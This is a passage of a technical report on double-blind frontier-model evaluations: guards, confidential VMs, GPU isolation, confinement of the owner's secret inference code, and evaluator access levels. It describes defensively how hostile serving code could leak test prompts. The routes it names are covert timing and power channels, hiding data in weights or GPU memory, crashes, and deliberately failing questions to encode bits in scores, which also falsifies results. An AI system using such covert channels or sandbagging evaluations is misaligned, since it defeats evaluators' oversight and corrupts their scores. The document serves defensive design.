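A separation kernel determines which communication lines exist between components, and a cross-domain guard determines what may pass along them. Rushby describes an early guard, the ACCAT Guard, which connected a highly classified system to a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, but those going down appeared on the screen of a Security Watch Officer, who decided whether to release them. The builders had put the guard on a security kernel that allowed only upward flow, so they needed programs exempt from that rule to handle everything going down, and verifying these programs took far more resources than planned.

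A human reviewer is slow, so later guards relied on fixed formats. Radiant Mercury, which the US Navy has used since the 1990s, checks structured messages against rules. A ship's position report, for example, has known fields for the vessel, the time and the coordinates. The guard can delete a field, make a coordinate less precise or reject a message with anything unexpected in it. Free text is much harder to check, because a filter can search it for forbidden words and strip hidden data from a file but cannot detect whether the choice of words encodes a message.

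One-way devices remove the need to inspect content in one direction because no data can flow that way. A data diode, for example, is typically an optical link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so it has to send extra copies or error-correcting data in case some is lost.

The NRL Pump, which Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed in 1993, restores acknowledgements. It stores messages from the low side and passes them to the high side. If the high side's acknowledgements went straight back, the high side could signal to the low side through their timing. The Pump therefore sends its own acknowledgements after random delays, whose average follows the high side's recent response time. This keeps the sender from flooding the receiver and leaves only a slow covert channel.

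Under Raise the Bar, NSA's current programme for cross-domain guards, filters should be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable (the RAIN principles). Independence means that a flaw in one filter should not recur in the next, so vendors use different implementations. Two parties who distrust each other can naturally achieve this by each writing one of the filters, provided that each may read the other's code.

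No guard or kernel closes every covert channel, so the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book, offered rules of thumb for channel speed. The Orange Book treated a channel below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings and one above 100 bits per second as high, because older computer terminals ran at about that speed. It also advised designers to make it possible to log the use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second.

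### Two equals in place of one authority

Military systems serve a single government, which owns the secrets at every level. That government can set the rules, clear a reviewer to read everything and punish anyone who cheats. In a double-blind evaluation, neither party can give the other orders.

The company and the institute therefore cannot be ordered as "high" and "low", because information flowing in both directions needs protection. A diode or a Pump cannot carry the whole exchange either, because each reply has to depend on a prompt. Rushby's separation kernel still applies because it enforces a list of permitted communication lines, regardless of the reasons for them. The Pump's principle also still applies. A component in the middle should decide when a message arrives, so that the sender's timing does not pass directly to the receiver.

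Certificates are much less convincing when the two parties share no common authority. NSA's penetration test may satisfy an American company, but a foreign institute might reasonably want more evidence, and the full technical report on INTEGRITY-178B is proprietary. A machine-checked proof works better between equal parties. seL4's code and proofs are public, so each party can run the checker itself, and they only have to argue about the assumptions.

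Human review would not work for the main exchange. Nobody in a double-blind evaluation has both parties' permission to read everything, as the watch officer could on the high side. The volume is also too great, since one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,000 hours to read the example run's 20 million tokens, or roughly 15 million words. Review remains practical for the final summary, which may be a single page. One of the owner's employees could check that it has the agreed form and that each rate has no more digits than the parties allowed.

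The Orange Book's thresholds don't transfer directly, because they limit the rate of a leak and the total matters more here. A channel of 1 bit per second, open for the example's run of just under three hours, would leak about 10,000 bits, enough for two of the institute's 300-token prompts. That loss is tolerable from a set of 10,000 prompts, but serious if a single prompt describes a dangerous method. At 100 bits per second, about 200 prompts would leak. The parties should agree on a total for each run and derive the permitted rate from it.

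The hardest difference to accommodate is how quickly the software changes. Aircraft makers could wait years for an evaluation because their software stayed in service for a long time, but a model company may change its inference kernels several times before such an evaluation ends. Rushby's division of labour helps because nobody has to certify the red software, which corresponds to the inference code here.

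The platform also changes with new processors, GPUs and firmware, and a multi-GPU server is far more complicated than the single PowerPC board in the INTEGRITY-178B evaluation. NSA gave up on certifying separation kernels for complex commodity machines even though it had its own attack team and a cooperative vendor, so two private parties are unlikely to succeed. They would do better to concentrate formal assurance on a small guard and treat the GPU server's isolation as well tested but unproven.

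## Choosing where to draw the boundary between the compartments

Parties who decide to separate their code can run it as two processes or at two privilege levels in one confidential VM, in two confidential VMs on one host, or on two machines.

A practical way to compare these placements is to suppose that the owner's secret code exploits and takes over the operating system beneath it, then check whether the code could reach the unsent prompts, the scoring rules or the guard. The code already has every prompt the harness has sent. The owner should likewise check whether a hostile harness could reach the weights.

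The speed of the connection between the compartments hardly affects where to draw the boundary. At four bytes per token, the prompts in the example total 12 MB and the replies 80 MB, spread over nearly three hours. An ordinary network cable can easily carry that, although an evaluation that records the model's internal activations would move far more data.

### Two processes in one confidential VM

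An operating system gives each process its own memory, and a sandbox restricts the process's system operations, such as opening files or network connections. The processes share everything below them, including the kernel, the GPU driver and the VM's memory key. Code that takes over the kernel can therefore access the harness, the unsent prompts and the guard.

The GPU driver makes such a takeover more likely. It runs partly inside the kernel, and inference code has to call it constantly to send work to the GPU, so a sandbox must leave this path open. A modern GPU driver is also a large and complicated target.

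The Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pilot used a weak form of this placement, with Google's model server behind a Unix domain socket. A guard could sit between the two ends of the socket, but a socket only adds a path for messages and doesn't stop a process from using others. Trask and colleagues describe no sandbox around the model server, so AVERI depended on the VM-wide restrictions and on Google's good faith.

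The hardware measures the VM as a unit, so software inside the VM has to measure the two processes separately. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *ENCLAVEX*. Its guest kernel contains an extra module, which the hardware's boot measurements cover. When an application runs, the module hashes it and signs the hash. A key service in its own enclave compares the hash with an agreed policy and releases the application's keys only if the two match. The additional check took about 0.015 seconds, compared with 1.16 seconds for attesting the VM and its GPU, and the system did not measurably slow inference.

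Schambach and colleagues wanted to stop an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, from opening a root shell in a confidential VM and reading its secrets. Their design also disables the kernel's memory-dumping functions. The design would do little against code that exploits the kernel, because the module that measures applications is part of that kernel. Their threat model excludes side channels, and two processes on one kernel have many, since each can slow the other through the caches, the scheduler and memory allocation.

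### Two privilege levels in one confidential VM

AMD's SEV-SNP can divide a confidential VM into four virtual machine privilege levels, from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor keeps a table of which levels can read, write or execute each page of memory, and that a small program at VMPL0 sets these permissions with a special instruction. An operating system at a less privileged level cannot override them.

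The code at VMPL0, the most privileged level, includes the guard and the program that manages memory, and both parties can review it. Each compartment runs at a less privileged level with its own kernel, and the GPU driver runs in the serving compartment. If the owner's code takes over the serving compartment's kernel, it still cannot read the harness or change the guard.

Virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs) form a hierarchy, but the model owner and the evaluator are equals. Neither party's secret code should run at VMPL0, the most privileged level, and the program that does run there must also prevent the more privileged of the two compartments from reading the other.

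To switch levels, the running code leaves a request in a buffer it shares with the host's hypervisor, which then resumes the VM at the other level. The hypervisor can delay the switch and see when it happens. More seriously, each level can contact the hypervisor directly, so a hostile kernel in the serving compartment could send the prompts to the host. The evaluator must therefore approve the kernel that runs beneath the owner's code. The kernel of a separate confidential VM would need the same approval, because that VM also shares memory with the host.

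At launch, AMD's security processor combines the VM's initial contents into one measurement. The program at VMPL0 must then measure whatever it loads into each compartment. This is safer than measuring from an ordinary kernel module because the compartments cannot tamper with the VMPL0 program.

Huang and colleagues used a privileged layer to keep a running hash of every input an application receives, in order. Only someone who knows the inputs can check the hash, and the evaluator knows its own prompts. A guard could use the same method to show that the serving compartment received exactly those prompts. The recording slowed inference by 0.5 to 2.6% for AlexNet, an older image classifier, and by 1.2 to 18.3% for the much smaller LeNet-5, depending on the batch size. Both models are too small for these figures to predict the slowdown for a trillion-parameter model.

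Intel and Arm have comparable features. Intel's TD partitioning lets a small hypervisor inside a confidential VM run further VMs, and Arm's planes divide a confidential VM into a controlling part and less privileged parts. Researchers have also built nested enclaves like the one in the Tyche prototype. Veil and vSGX are similar systems, but according to Schambach and colleagues their attestation covers only the processor, not the GPU.

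The main drawback of privilege levels is the engineering work. The parties would have to add a guard to the VMPL0 software, test that the GPU driver works from a lower level, and review the result. The compartments would still share a processor and its caches, so the separation does not remove timing channels.

### Two confidential VMs on one host

When each compartment runs in a separate VM, it has its own kernel, memory key and hardware-signed measurement. Each party can check the other's VM directly, without relying on software to measure the compartments inside a shared VM. An exploit in the serving VM's kernel or GPU driver no longer exposes the harness. To cross the boundary, an attacker would need a flaw in something the VMs share, such as the processor or its firmware.

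The guard should run somewhere that neither party controls, such as a third, small confidential VM. The host operates the memory or virtual network that carries messages between the VMs, so the VMs have to encrypt and authenticate those messages with keys tied to their attestation reports. The host can still see when each message passes and its approximate size.

This arrangement needs less new software than privilege levels do. In its August 2025 software release notes, NVIDIA (2025) announced support for several confidential VMs on one server with Hopper GPUs, with one GPU per VM. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers describe a ready-made design based on Kata Containers, which puts each group of containers in its own VM. The evaluation and guard VMs need only some processor cores and memory. They don't add to the overhead of GPU encryption, which arises between the serving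 VM and its GPUs.

The remaining side channels run through shared hardware, mainly the CPU's caches. Eight-GPU servers often have two CPUs, so the parties can reduce the risk of leaks by putting the VMs on separate ones. However, the host controls where each VM runs, and the parties may be unable to verify the placement from inside the VMs.

The model owner could rent an unrelated VM on the same host and use it to receive signals from the serving code. That VM would be a more dangerous receiver than the harness because it can have a network connection. The parties should therefore rent the whole server and list every VM on it in the launch manifest.

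### Two machines

Separate machines share no processor, cache or memory, and each produces its own attestation. They can also use processors from different manufacturers, so a flaw in AMD's enclaves, for example, would not expose weights on an Intel machine.

The guard can also have its own machine, such as the small Arm computer running seL4 suggested earlier. But the guard sees every prompt and reply, and if the computer has no enclave, anyone with physical access might read its memory, so it would have to be kept in a sealed case or a room that both parties supervise. A guard in a confidential VM is backed by weaker proofs but is better protected against the host, which probably matters more in a rented data centre.

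An evaluation machine needs no GPU, so it should cost far less than an eight-GPU server. The network adds perhaps a millisecond to a reply that takes many seconds to generate. Most of the extra work is securing a second host and making sure its network connects only to the guard.

Some channels remain even with two machines. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters and event timers in confidential mode to limit side channels, but Asad and Grunseid timed operations with another clock, the GPU's global timer register. Secret code can therefore still control its own delays precisely.

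Power consumption is another channel. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a GPU drew 687 W when kept busy and 543 W when encrypted transfers made it wait between steps. Secret code could create such pauses deliberately, and anyone reading the server's power meter could decode them.

### Which compartment gets the GPUs

The serving compartment should have every GPU that runs the model. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the host assigns whole GPUs to a confidential VM, and only the driver in that VM can use them. The driver passes encrypted data to the GPU through a staging area called a bounce buffer, which the host can also read. The driver adds an authentication tag, a short code that lets the GPU detect any change to the data. The driver and GPU also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so if the host replays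 an old message, the counts don't match and the check fails.

Bounce buffers are slow, but they help keep the compartments apart. The processor lets the GPU reach only the pages that the VM has marked as shared, so a faulty GPU cannot read the private memory of either compartment, even if both are in one VM. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a GPU access a VM's private memory directly over an encrypted link. This should be faster, but the separation between two compartments in one VM would then also depend on the GPU not reading the wrong pages. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that TDISP support was not yet shipping on their set-up.

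Dividing one GPU between the compartments is not a good alternative. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a chip into partitions, each with its own computing units and portion of memory. The partitions still share the chip's firmware, power supply and connection to the processor, so they are a doubtful boundary against code written to leak information. Nertney and Mandakolathur list no mode that gives parts of one GPU to different confidential VMs. The August 2025 release notes also rule out Multi-Process Service, which lets several processes use a GPU at once.

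The harness normally needs no GPU, but the evaluator may want to score the replies with a private grading model. If that model ran on the owner's GPUs, the driver in the serving compartment would control it. The evaluator can ask for a separate GPU, or the two models can take turns on the same GPUs. After the owner's model has answered every prompt, the system stores the 80 MB of replies, shuts down the serving VM and resets the GPUs, which destroys their encryption keys. The parties then attest the GPUs again before the grading model starts. Taking turns adds some time but requires no partitioning.

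### How many GPUs one compartment can span

In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA still limited a confidential VM to one Blackwell B200 but called the limit temporary. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s in 2026, and NVIDIA now lists a maximum of eight for both the B200 and the newer B300. The older Hopper generation can also put eight GPUs in one confidential VM, but Nertney and Mandakolathur say this works only on air-cooled servers where one VM receives all eight. Unlike Blackwell, Hopper does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so an owner who needs several Hopper GPUs must accept that someone able to tap the links inside the server could read the data passing over them.

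The example's 1 TB model fits on eight B200s but not on eight H100s:

| Eight-GPU server | Total GPU memory | Left after 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB each | 640 GB | Does not fit |
| H200, 141 GB each | 1,128 GB | 128 GB |
| B200, 183 GB usable each | 1,464 GB | 464 GB |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. If we assume 300 KB per token, a 300-token prompt with its 2,000-token reply takes about 0.7 GB. The B200 server could then handle roughly 600 prompts at once, with some memory to spare, and the H200 server fewer than 200. Fine-tuning needs much more memory.

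Whether the model fits in GPU memory matters more in confidential mode because encrypted transfers from the processor to the GPU are slow. Asad and Grunseid report rates between 3.5 and about 10 GB per second for each GPU, compared with 51.6 without encryption. Copying 125 GB of weights to each of eight GPUs takes between 13 and 36 seconds if all the copies run in parallel. That delay is acceptable once, at the start, but a model that did not fit would have to move weights back and forth throughout the run, and the delays would quickly add up.

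A model too large for one server is much harder to run confidentially. Servers normally exchange GPU data through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks it. The data must instead go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU. The serving compartment would also have its own network connection, which the evaluator would have to restrict. Trask and colleagues name server clusters as the next step for double-blind evaluation because frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

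NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, which could remove the eight-GPU limit. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system encrypts data on its high-speed links and provides hardware attestation. The evidence comes from NVIDIA, which also promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale in *Confidential AI Solutions*. Until outsiders have tested such a rack, parties with a model that fits on eight GPUs have little reason to depend on one.

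### How much speed confidential inference costs

Published measurements of the loss range from about 1% to more than 60%. The table below covers three recent sets of tests, all by groups with some commercial interest. Schambach and colleagues are the most independent because most work at a university or a cloud company, although two have ties to Scontain, which sells the security software they used. The figures compare confidential mode with the same hardware running without it, and all the systems used Intel TDX.

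| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues (university and vendors) | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 128 tokens in and 128 out, batches of 1 to 64 | 35.0–62.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | Eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
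| NVIDIA (manufacturer) | HGX B300 server, tuned software | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid's experiments explain most of this spread. A GPU computes just as fast in confidential mode, but each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. The cost per generation step is then roughly

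extra time = number of commands × 12 microseconds.

In one test, the serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, for a predicted delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The delay is the same for large and small steps, so it slows small models and small batches the most. Consistent with this, Schambach and colleagues found that losses shrank as batches grew, and they note that the academic study *Confidential LLM Inference* had found the same pattern on the H100.

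The remedy is to record a sequence of commands once, as what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and start it with a single command. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. Software also has to copy each new token back to the CPU without making the GPU wait. Asad and Grunseid had to add this copying method themselves, so an owner cannot assume its serving code already has it.

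When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting NVLink causes a slowdown that software cannot remove. It reduced the bandwidth of common group operations by about 10%. The effect on a whole run shrinks as replies get longer, because most of the traffic that doesn't overlap with computation occurs while the model processes the prompt. In single runs on eight B200s, the slowdown fell from 14.4% with 256-token replies to 1.1% with 2,048-token replies, though repeated runs put the figure for the longer replies nearer 3%.

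The example has 2,000-token replies, so a loss of around 3% is a reasonable first guess, although the example's model is more than four times the size of MiniMax-M2.7. That would add about five minutes to a run of just under three hours. With a 39% loss, the same run would take about four and a half hours. Even this is tolerable for an occasional evaluation, so poor performance would justify fixing the software but not giving up the enclave. The owner should measure the loss with its own kernels before the parties book the server.

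### Choosing a placement

| Placement | What the compartments still share | Separate measurements | Main side channels left | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sandboxed processes | Kernel, GPU driver, memory key, processor | Only by software in the shared kernel | Kernel activity, caches, power | Very low |
| Two privilege levels | VMPL0 software or its equivalent, processor | By the most privileged level | Caches, switches through the host, power | Much new engineering |
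| Two confidential VMs | Processor and its firmware | By the hardware, for each VM | Caches, message timing, power | Some cores and memory, encrypted messages |
| Two machines | The guard and the network | By the hardware, for each machine | Message timing, power | A second machine and a locked-down network |

If the parties fear only accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log, two sandboxed processes are enough. If code they haven't read might be hostile, they should use at least two confidential VMs on a server they rent in full. They should move to two machines if they cannot accept leaks through a shared processor, or if the cloud provider will not commit to keeping other customers off the server. Privilege levels make sense mainly when the provider offers just one confidential VM per GPU server and the parties are able to review the software that runs at the most privileged level.

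The institute should use two machines, with the company's model on eight B200s and the test harness on a server without GPUs. The test prompts are hard to replace, and the second machine would add little to the total price.

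## Confining inference code that the evaluator cannot read

Separate machines keep the company's inference code away from the harness and the unsent prompts, but they don't stop the code from leaking the prompts it processes. This is Lampson's confinement problem, in which a customer wants to use a service without letting it leak the customer's data. A solution does not have to keep every service working, and a dishonest service may get stuck when it tries to leak something.

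Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation: the confined program never calls another program. He considered this impractical because it would rule out even innocent-looking requests to the operating system. But such requests can leak information. For example, if a system won't open a file for writing while another program is reading it, a service can send bits by opening and closing a file while the service's owner keeps trying to open it for writing and notes when the attempt fails.

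He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if the customer trusts them or they are confined too. The confined program must also keep no memory between calls. Where some output has to leave, the customer decides what it may look like and a trusted supervisor enforces this, for example by slowing the program down. If enforcement is too inefficient, the customer can accept a leak up to a limit they set.

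### Ways the prompts could get out

| Path | How unread code could use it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Send prompts to the owner's server | No network device, only a link to the guard |
| Disk | Save prompts in a file for the owner to collect | Temporary files in encrypted memory only |
| Logs and crash reports | Put prompts in an error message, or crash so that a memory dump contains them | No logs or dumps leave the compartment |
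| State kept between sessions | Store prompts and return them when the owner next uses the system | Erase everything after the run |
| Signals to the host | Vary memory use, device activity or power in a pattern | Few contacts with the host, and a limit on what remains |
| The model's answers | Hide information in the wording or the scores | Keep answers from the owner and restrict the summary |

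The model's answers go to the evaluator, which already has the prompts, so information hidden in an answer does no harm until someone shows that answer to the owner, for instance by publishing a sample transcript. A summary of the scores can reveal much less to the owner. If the owner receives pass rates for ten categories, each rounded to a whole percentage, the code can fail questions on purpose to set each rate to one of 101 values. This can convey about 67 bits, or four tokens, but it also falsifies the scores.

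### Starting secret code in a sandbox

The serving VM starts with an operating system and a loader that both parties have reviewed and the hardware has measured. The loader fetches the owner's encrypted code and weights, decrypts them and compares their hashes with the launch manifest. It then starts the code as an ordinary process without administrator rights.

The owner's code can load weights and prepare its kernels before any prompts arrive. The loader then closes every connection used for this preparation before the guard passes the first prompt. No one may reopen those connections during the run.

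A system-call filter limits which operating system services the process can use. After startup, an inference process needs to manage memory, wait for events, exchange messages with the guard and use the GPU driver. The filter can block nearly everything else, including opening network connections and starting other programs. However, Linux's standard filter, seccomp, can check only the numbers passed with a call. Requests to the GPU driver usually contain a pointer to a larger block of data, which seccomp cannot inspect.

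*Cabin* (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024) puts a stronger barrier in front of the kernel. It runs the untrusted process at a less privileged VMPL on an AMD processor, with a small proxy kernel between the process and the main operating system. This slowed Nbench, a set of small processor tests, by about 5%, but each system call through the proxy takes several times as long. Code that often calls the GPU driver could therefore slow down more.

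The VM should have no network device except its link to the guard. A small reviewed program can operate that link and give the owner's process a local socket, so the process cannot choose where messages go. The VM should also refuse remote logins. Trask and colleagues warn that an administrator with SSH access could change the software after the enclave had signed its measurements.

The loader should make the weight files read-only, because otherwise the serving code could easily hide prompts in them. The institute's 3 million prompt tokens contain 51 million bits, so hiding them in a trillion weights would mean changing about one bit for every 20,000 weights, and probably nobody would notice the effect on the model's behaviour. GPU code may still be able to change the copy of the weights in GPU memory, so the owner must not get that copy back either, and doesn't need it because it already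 has the original.

Temporary files belong in the VM's encrypted memory, and the system should have no swap file, because swapping would write memory contents to disk. At the end, the loader stops the process and shuts down the VM, which destroys its memory key. The system then resets the GPUs, and on Hopper the reset must also clear their unencrypted memory.

The parties also have to disable debugging, crash dumps and telemetry (usage data that software sends to its maker). Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if an enclave can decrypt the weights in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the enclave too. With these features disabled, the owner loses information it would normally use to fix faults, so it should first test the set-up with public prompts of the same length as the evaluator's.

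Even a crash without a report can leak information. An owner that learns which of 10,000 prompts stopped the program receives up to 13 bits. The evaluator can tell the owner only that the run failed. The launch manifest should also limit the number of restarts.

### Controlling where data may flow

Unlike a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do, information-flow control restricts where data can go, whichever program handles it. Each piece of data carries a label, a set of tags naming the parties whose secrets it may contain. A program that reads the data acquires those tags, and everything it writes afterwards carries them too. Each party can remove only its own tag.

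In the institute's case, the prompts carry the evaluator's tag, E, and the weights carry the owner's tag, O. The serving code has the label {O} after loading the weights and {E, O} after reading a prompt. Its replies carry both tags. The harness gains both tags when it reads the replies, and the summary it produces carries them too. The system releases the summary only after each party has removed its own tag. The serving code cannot send a prompt to the owner, because the owner has no right to remove E.

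This method cautiously treats every output as secret, even if it has nothing to do with the prompt. Tracking individual variables would be more precise, but the system would have to follow them through the owner's compiled kernels. With two compartments and one guard, fixed connections achieve much the same as labels. Labels become more useful when the evaluator adds a private grading model or other components that handle both parties' data.

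### Ryoan, Chiron and Erebor

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) combines labels with a sandbox inside an SGX enclave. Users trust Ryoan's public code instead of the secret service it runs. The sandbox builds on Google's Native Client, which disassembles a program and checks the instructions before running it. An accepted program cannot reach memory outside its own area or call the operating system directly. Ryoan also bans code generated at runtime, because the checker would not have inspected it.

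A Ryoan program can use files and the network while it starts. Once it has read a user's data, it can only use memory and temporary files inside the enclave. It receives each input once. A formula agreed in advance sets the length of the output based on the length of the input. Ryoan pads shorter outputs and cuts longer ones, then resets the program to its state before the input arrived.

Ryoan was between 27% (image recognition) and 419% (health data analysis) slower than ordinary Linux. The health analysis took about a millisecond per item, so Ryoan's fixed work for each item was a large part of the total. Images took about two seconds each. A language model's reply takes many seconds, so its slowdown should be closer to the image result. However, Hunt and colleagues had to estimate part of the slowdown because the processor features they needed were not yet on sale.

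Ryoan assumes that the hardware does not leak, and its threat model excludes covert channels through caches, memory-page accesses and execution time. An evaluator that suspects deliberate leaks has to deal with these separately. Ryoan does limit the execution-time channel to one use per request, but if a user repeats an input, a program with access to random numbers can leak a different bit each time until it has leaked the whole input. Evaluators often sample several answers to one prompt, so they should count each repeat when they calculate how much could leak.

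*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) adapts Ryoan to machine learning. A customer trains a model on private data using a provider's model design, which the customer never sees. The provider's code runs in the sandbox, which bans generated code, but the framework Theano trains models quickly by generating and compiling code for each one. Chiron therefore keeps Theano and a compiler outside the sandbox but inside the enclave. The provider's secret code passes them a description of the model, and these public tools generate and run the training code.

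Training on CIFAR, a set of small images, took 4 to 20% longer than usual. For a larger image set, *Chiron* reports a 16% slowdown in its text, but its table lists 38.85 hours with Chiron and 39.83 without it, so the 16% figure is doubtful. Answering queries with the trained model took less than 1% longer. That model had 6 million parameters, and the example's has about 170,000 times as many.

Chiron has the same hardware weaknesses as Ryoan and adds some timing channels. For instance, the provider's code can encode information in the number of training rounds. Hunt and colleagues say such channels can leak dozens of bits. In the example, that would be a few tokens, which is tolerable for most prompts but enough to identify which known benchmark the evaluator is using.

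In *Erebor*, Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025) extend confinement to confidential VMs. They assume that the service and even the operating system inside the VM may deliberately disclose a client's data. Erebor processes the data in a container that outside components cannot read, and a monitor restricts what the container can send through memory or through software-controlled exits, whether direct or covert.

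The monitor in *Erebor* relies on privilege separation inside the kernel. In designs of this type, only a small part of the kernel can perform the most sensitive operations, such as changing memory mappings, and the rest must call it to perform them. The evaluator must trust that small part and the hardware, but a flaw elsewhere in the kernel doesn't necessarily expose the prompts. This suits a serving VM better than Ryoan's approach, because the owner's program doesn't have to fit in an SGX enclave. Leaks through channels that software does not control, such as caches and power use, need other defences.

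### What a CPU sandbox misses on the GPU

Ryoan's checker inspects CPU instructions and treats GPU kernels as data. Chiron could not use GPUs at all because the GPUs of 2018 had no enclaves. A monitor in the VM's kernel, like Erebor's, can restrict the GPU driver's use of memory, but it does not check the instructions that run on the GPU.

A system-call filter also sees little of the GPU's work. A program normally sets up a queue in memory that the GPU can read and then adds commands to it directly, without a system call for each one. A secret kernel can use this freedom in several ways:

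- It can copy prompts into spare GPU memory and read them again during later requests. The example's eight B200s have 464 GB left after loading the weights, and the prompts take up 12 MB.
- It can pass prompts to other GPUs in the serving compartment.
- It can vary its running time or power consumption to send a signal.
- It can return malformed data that exploits a flaw in the driver.

A secret driver would be more dangerous than a secret kernel, because it could copy unencrypted prompts into the staging area that the host can read. It could also enable debugging features or performance counters, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the risks of accelerators. The owner should therefore supply its own kernels but use the manufacturer's standard driver and firmware, in the versions listed in the launch manifest.

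The practical way to confine the kernels is to control what leaves the compartment. If the serving VM has sole use of its GPUs, sends messages only through the guard and has all its memory erased at the end, a prompt hidden in GPU memory stays there until that erasure. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) likewise restricts the input and output of large untrusted computations such as language-model training. The researchers note that the software is large and changes quickly, which also makes it hard to review.

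An additional layer could be modeled on Chiron's toolchain. The owner could write its kernels in a language such as Triton, and a public compiler inside the enclave could translate them, adding a check to each memory access. The evaluator would review the compiler without seeing the kernels. Hunt and colleagues report that similar checks in Native Client slowed some processor benchmarks by as much as 43%, but the slowdown on a GPU could be quite different. The method also would not work for kernels that the owner has tuned by hand in machine code, which may be the ones it most wants to protect. The institute should probably not require it, because a kernel that stays within its own buffers can still send signals through timing.

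### Caches, batching and shared state

An owner may object that fast inference depends on the memory that Lampson's rule forbids. Serving software keeps intermediate results, processes many prompts together and adjusts to traffic, so a confined system that forgot everything after each token would be useless.

The most important of these stores is the key-value cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the tokens it has processed. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. For a 300-token prompt and a 2,000-token reply, that means about 2.6 million token computations instead of 2,300. But this cache is used for only one reply, so the software can delete it when the reply ends.

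Other kinds of shared state have to last longer, but none has to outlast the session:

| Shared state | What it does | How long it can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache | Avoids repeating work within a reply | Until the reply ends |
| Prefix cache | Reuses work when prompts begin with the same text | Until the session ends |
| Batching | Processes several prompts at each step | Within one evaluator's prompts |
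| Compiled kernels and tuning results | Adapt the code to the GPUs | Until the session ends, and never returned to the owner |
| Usage statistics | Help the owner improve its service | Not kept |

The main condition is that the evaluator has the serving compartment to itself. Every prompt in a double-blind evaluation comes from the evaluator, so batching mixes only the evaluator's own secrets. In a public service, one batch may contain several customers' prompts, and a customer working for the owner could watch how the other customers' prompts affect its replies.

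Hunt and colleagues allow Ryoan's users to batch several inputs before a reset, but warn that a program can then collect secrets and release them slowly. For example, an email filter could find a password in one message and leak it through the processing times of later ones. Ryoan can reset a program in less than 10 milliseconds by restoring only the memory pages that changed. A GPU version would have to leave the weights in place and clear everything else, which is safe only if the secret kernels cannot write to the weights.

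Without such a feature, the institute can have the loader restart the serving process and reload the weights. Doing this after every prompt would be far too slow, because at 13 to 36 seconds per reload, the 10,000 prompts would need 36 to 100 hours of loading alone. Restarting after each batch takes much less time. The B200 server can handle about 600 prompts at once, so there are 17 batches, and reloading adds roughly 4 to 10 minutes to a run of just under three hours. The GPUs also sit partly idle at the end of each batch while the longest replies finish. The VM needs more than 1 TB of main memory, because the loader has to keep a clean copy of the weights there.

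Restarts would greatly limit a slow leak. Each batch lasts about ten minutes, so a covert channel of 1 bit per second could carry around 600 bits before a restart erased the prompts. A 300-token prompt contains 5,100 bits, although the code could use the model to compress the text. The institute should accept the extra minutes that restarts take for its most dangerous prompts, and run the rest in one session with caching and batching switched on.

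## Setting how much of the model the evaluator can query

The company also has to protect its model from the harness. A harness that receives only text can miss things that the model's internal numbers would reveal, but those numbers also reveal more about the weights. The more access the harness has, the more the company could lose if someone broke into the evaluation compartment or if the harness hid information about the model in the summary.

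The table lists six levels and how much data each would pass to the harness in the example run. The amounts assume 16-bit numbers and a hidden width of 16,384, which is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent one token.

| Level | What the harness receives | Data in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The model's replies | 43 MB |
| Text with controls | Replies without safety filters, at settings the evaluator chooses | 43 MB |
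| Token probabilities | The 20 likeliest tokens at each step, with their probabilities | 1.7 GB |
| Full logits | The raw score of every token in the vocabulary at each step | 5.2 TB |
| Activations | The numbers that pass between the model's layers | 0.66 TB for each layer recorded |
| Gradients | How an output would change if the model's internal numbers changed slightly | 0.1 TB, for one output per prompt and its input tokens only |

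Evaluators usually distinguish three classes of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and reading replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some fine-tuning. White-box access lets the evaluator read and change the internal state, compute gradients and fine-tune the model towards any objective. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that companies, evaluators and governments adopt these terms.

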